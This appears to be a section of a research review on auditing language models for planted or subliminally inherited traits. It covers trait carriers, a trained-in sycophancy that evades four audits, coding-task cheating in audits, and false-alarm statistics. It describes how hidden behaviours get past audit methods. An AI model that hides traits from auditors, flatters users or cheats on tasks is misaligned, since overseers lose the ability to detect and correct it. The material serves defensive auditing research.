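How easily an auditor finds a planted trait depends partly on how the researchers planted it. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues made 61 models of about a billion parameters, each with one of three harmless traits, including a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often.

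Even so, methods that read activations did much better on some of these models than on others. The training method that made a trait easiest to read varied with the trait, the base model and the auditing method. The most consistent pattern was that a trait was often harder to read when the researchers had included it in the data for the model's original preference training than when they had added it afterwards.

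Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 students on answers from models that had the traits. These students were generally much harder to read than the other models, which is worrying because students that inherit a preference are also produced by distillation. But the comparison is loose, because these students learned from answers that openly show the trait, and the researchers gave teacher and student different base models to avoid subliminal learning. Minder and colleagues did find a readable trace in a student that had inherited a preference for cats from training on numbers.

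Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that a test model should also keep the base model's abilities and otherwise write and compute much as the base model does. They examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. The models' reasoning on school mathematics was easy to distinguish from the base model's, and their conversation had become worse. They then retrained the models with DPO, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens became better at revealing the hidden rule, most of all in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

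Unrealistic training can therefore distort audit results by making preferences either easier or harder to find. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training leaves an unnaturally clear trace, but here damaged models were harder to interpret.

Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases in Llama-3.1-8B, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of the resulting models. A tool that reads activations found more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (ρ = 0.49), but less of a gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (ρ = −0.40). The agent's success without such tools correlated strongly with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (ρ = 0.79).

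These results are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that their criteria are only proxies for realism. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's style and abilities, so the test model closest to its base isn't necessarily the most realistic one.

Wang and colleagues also depart from Minder and colleagues' advice to mix in unrelated data. They advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so, because their models picked up its style, such as a fondness for bullet points. Their medical models had almost no readable trace to begin with, so mixing had little to fix. They prefer to move the trained weights part of the way back to the base model:

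*W*(new) = (1 − *q*) *W*(base) + *q* *W*(trained)

In one model with an age bias, setting *q* = 0.8 made the model more like its base model in other respects, but the bias appeared as often as before.

### Matching the audit to the carrier

A larger set of test models wouldn't help an auditor who examines the wrong part of the system. Madl (2026) argues in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the choice of audit depends on the carrier, the part of the system whose removal stops the trait from being passed on.

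The first audit in this argument takes place before the student trains. If *D* is the weight change that gave the teacher its trait, and *d*₀ is the direction of the student's first update on the teacher's data, then

coverage = cos(*d*₀, *D*) = (*d*₀ · *D*) / (‖*d*₀‖ ‖*D*‖)

In the earlier example with two weights, the cosine of 0.45 is the coverage. The teacher had changed only the first weight, but the output was twice as sensitive to the second. With inputs that made the output twice as sensitive to the first weight instead, coverage would rise to 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. The same teacher can therefore have a stronger or weaker effect depending on the inputs in the training data.

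Madl tested coverage on Cloud and colleagues' small digit classifier, using 54 kinds of random noise as training inputs. Coverage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's accuracy on digits, while the size of the first update predicted accuracy poorly. Madl also used coverage to predict the accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any student on them, with an average error of about six percentage points. Madl had expected one of these, noise with only fine detail, to transfer little, but the accuracy predicted from coverage was 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%.

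Coverage is undefined for the original owl experiment, because *D* is zero for a prompted teacher.

#### Single words

Madl fine-tuned language-model teachers to give one word, such as "seven" or "owl", a high probability. The students, built from Pythia-410M or Qwen3.5-0.8B, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that word. The word's probability in the students still rose from below 0.0001 to about 0.5 on Pythia and 0.6 on Qwen.

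In this case, the preference passes from teacher to student through the overlap between rows of the unembedding. A teacher that favours "seven" also gives more probability to "eight" and "nine", whose rows are similar, and a student that learns to favour those words also gives more probability to "seven". When Madl removed the part of the row for "seven" that it shared with its nearest neighbours, the probability of "seven" fell below 0.001. A comparable random edit had no effect.

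This supports the overlap Zur and colleagues proposed, but in an easier setting, because the student learns from full probabilities that include obviously related words. When students trained on number sequences, the probability of a favoured digit rose only to 0.017. The same edit removed that effect too, but Madl doesn't claim overlap is the main carrier there. The experiments also measure how readily a model writes a word, which isn't the same as preferring the thing the word names.

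Coverage isn't a safe test for these traits, because models trained separately on similar text develop similar overlaps. One student, which came from a separately trained sibling of Pythia, had a coverage of 0.07, compared with 0.29 for a student that shared the teacher's base model, but it picked up the word at least as readily. An auditor who relied on coverage would have wrongly cleared it. This is compatible with the finding that owl numbers don't pass between models, since many models represent "seven" and "eight" similarly, while the link between owls and particular digits is specific to one model.

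The word is easy to find once the student has trained. Madl compared each token's probability in the student with its probability in control students whose teachers had no trait, then ranked the tokens by how unusual the increase was. The right word was among the top five for all 32 students tested.

#### Sycophancy

A behaviour that depends on the situation is harder to find. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true, and measured how much of this sycophancy a student picked up:

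transfer = (rise in agreement with false claims) − (rise in agreement with true claims)

A student that just says "yes" more often scores zero. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities on prompts containing factual claims, excluding the probabilities of words such as "yes" and "wrong". On Gemma-3-1B, they acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Also excluding all words with similar rows only reduced this to 59%, although the same step had almost eliminated the transfer of single words.

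Madl then swapped the unembeddings of the student and the original model. The student kept its sycophancy, and the original model showed almost none, so what carries the sycophancy is in the rest of the student's network.

Madl reports that this kind of behaviour evades four audits, but not all of them are clear misses:

- Coverage was slightly positive, at about 0.06, but varied too little to serve as a warning.
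- The scan for unusual words did raise an alarm. It found no word that carried the behaviour, and editing the rows of the flagged words didn't remove it.
- An attempt to block any trait by evening out the unembedding acts on the wrong part of the network. In the tests on single words, it ruined the model before it removed the trait.
- A search for a prompt that brings out the behaviour failed, but Madl ran this test on a harmless stand-in for a backdoor instead of on sycophancy.

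An auditor who suspected sycophancy could find it as Madl did, by making false claims to the student and counting how often it agrees. The result therefore applies only to auditors who don't know what to look for. It also doesn't cover SALVE, activation differences, cartridges or introspection adapters, which were not among the four audits.

The evidence for the separate claims varies a good deal in strength.

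| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage predicts transfer in the digit classifier | 54 kinds of noise, plus five predictions made in advance | Strong for this network; weaker in a small transformer (ρ = 0.45) |
| Overlap in the unembedding carries single words | Edits in several runs on two model families, and in one model of 6.9 billion parameters | Repeated causal tests, but of words and not preferences |
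| The same overlap matters for number sequences | Six digits, two model families | Present but small |
| Coverage is not a dependable screen for language models | 50 words in each of two models | Good negative evidence: no better than chance on Qwen, and only a correlation on Pythia |
| A scan finds the word after training | 32 students, two model families | Repeated, but needs control students |
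| Sycophancy has its carrier outside the unembedding | Two model families, about 20 test facts | Repeated causal tests on few questions |
| Audits miss such behaviours | Four audits, two model families | A demonstration for these audits only |

Madl has no test that identifies an unknown trait's carrier before the student trains. Auditors should therefore combine audits that examine different parts of the system, since a clean result from one may only mean that the trait is elsewhere.

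### What the error rates imply

No method for finding inherited preferences has a well-measured false-alarm rate. The weight lens comes closest, but its test included only ten neutral students.

Suppose an audit raises no alarm on ten neutral models. If its true false-alarm rate is *f*, the probability of this result is (1 − *f*)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

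(1 − *f*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten neutral models without an alarm are thus compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. An auditor would need 59 such models to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the neutral models are independent examples of the models the auditor will meet, but ten students from a single training recipe are not.

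Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if the trait is rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 carries a trait, and an audit detects it 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other models. For 10,000 models, this gives:

| | Has the trait | Doesn't have the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. If the false-alarm rate were 26%, the share would fall to about 3%.

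An auditor can improve these odds with a second audit. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 77% of the models flagged by both audits will have the trait. Two methods that use the same activation differences probably share many errors, so the second audit should work differently. Flags are also more reliable when the auditor already has good reason to suspect the models. If half the models audited have the trait, 95% of those flagged by a single audit will have it.

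In the table, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has the trait from 1% to about 0.1% because the detection rate is high. At a detection rate of 22%, about what the agent achieved on the hardest AuditBench models, a clean result would lower the chance only to 0.8%, so the auditor would learn almost nothing from it.

### Choosing an audit

Developers typically audit a model before release by prompting it and observing the answers, according to Kane and colleagues. In 2025, Anthropic also used auditing agents on Claude Opus 4. One agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and, in a separate test, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Developers usually have the training data and the base model, so they could train neutral students as controls. Outsiders can seldom do this well.

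An inherited preference can depend on the system prompt, so auditors have the best chance of finding it when they test the model with the system prompt used in training. Tests with the deployment prompt show what users will encounter.

Audit conversations often look little like real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, this raised Petri's score on their measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8% but didn't significantly change the rate of cheating.

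The table below shows which methods an auditor can use, depending on what they have. They should also run each method they use on comparable models or data without the trait.

| What the auditor has | Method | Prompt context | What a clean result shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and the base model | Search for the prompt that best explains the data (SALVE), then compare it with rival prompts | The system prompt and format in the data | The search found no simple instruction behind the data | That the data is harmless; the teacher may have been steered, or only a small part of the data may carry a trait |
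| Training data only | Use an open pretrained model to compare descriptions of suspected teachers | The format in the data | The data doesn't favour the suspected traits | Anything about other traits, or much about numbers from an unrelated model |
| Weights of the fine-tuned model and the base model | Activation differences, the weight lens or a cartridge | Varied unrelated text, with and without the training prompt | There is no strong general shift toward something the method can name | That the model has no weak or conditional trait, or one that varied training data has obscured |
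| Weights of the fine-tuned model only | Train a few weights on a suspected behaviour and on control behaviours | Plain prompts, and the training prompt if known | The model learns the suspected behaviour no more easily than the others | That the behaviour is absent; some are hard to teach even to models that have them |
| Outputs only | An agent with large batches of varied prompts, and repeated choices between options | The deployment prompt, likely training prompts and several others | The trait is rare in the situations tested | That it is absent under other prompts, or too weak to appear in sampled answers |
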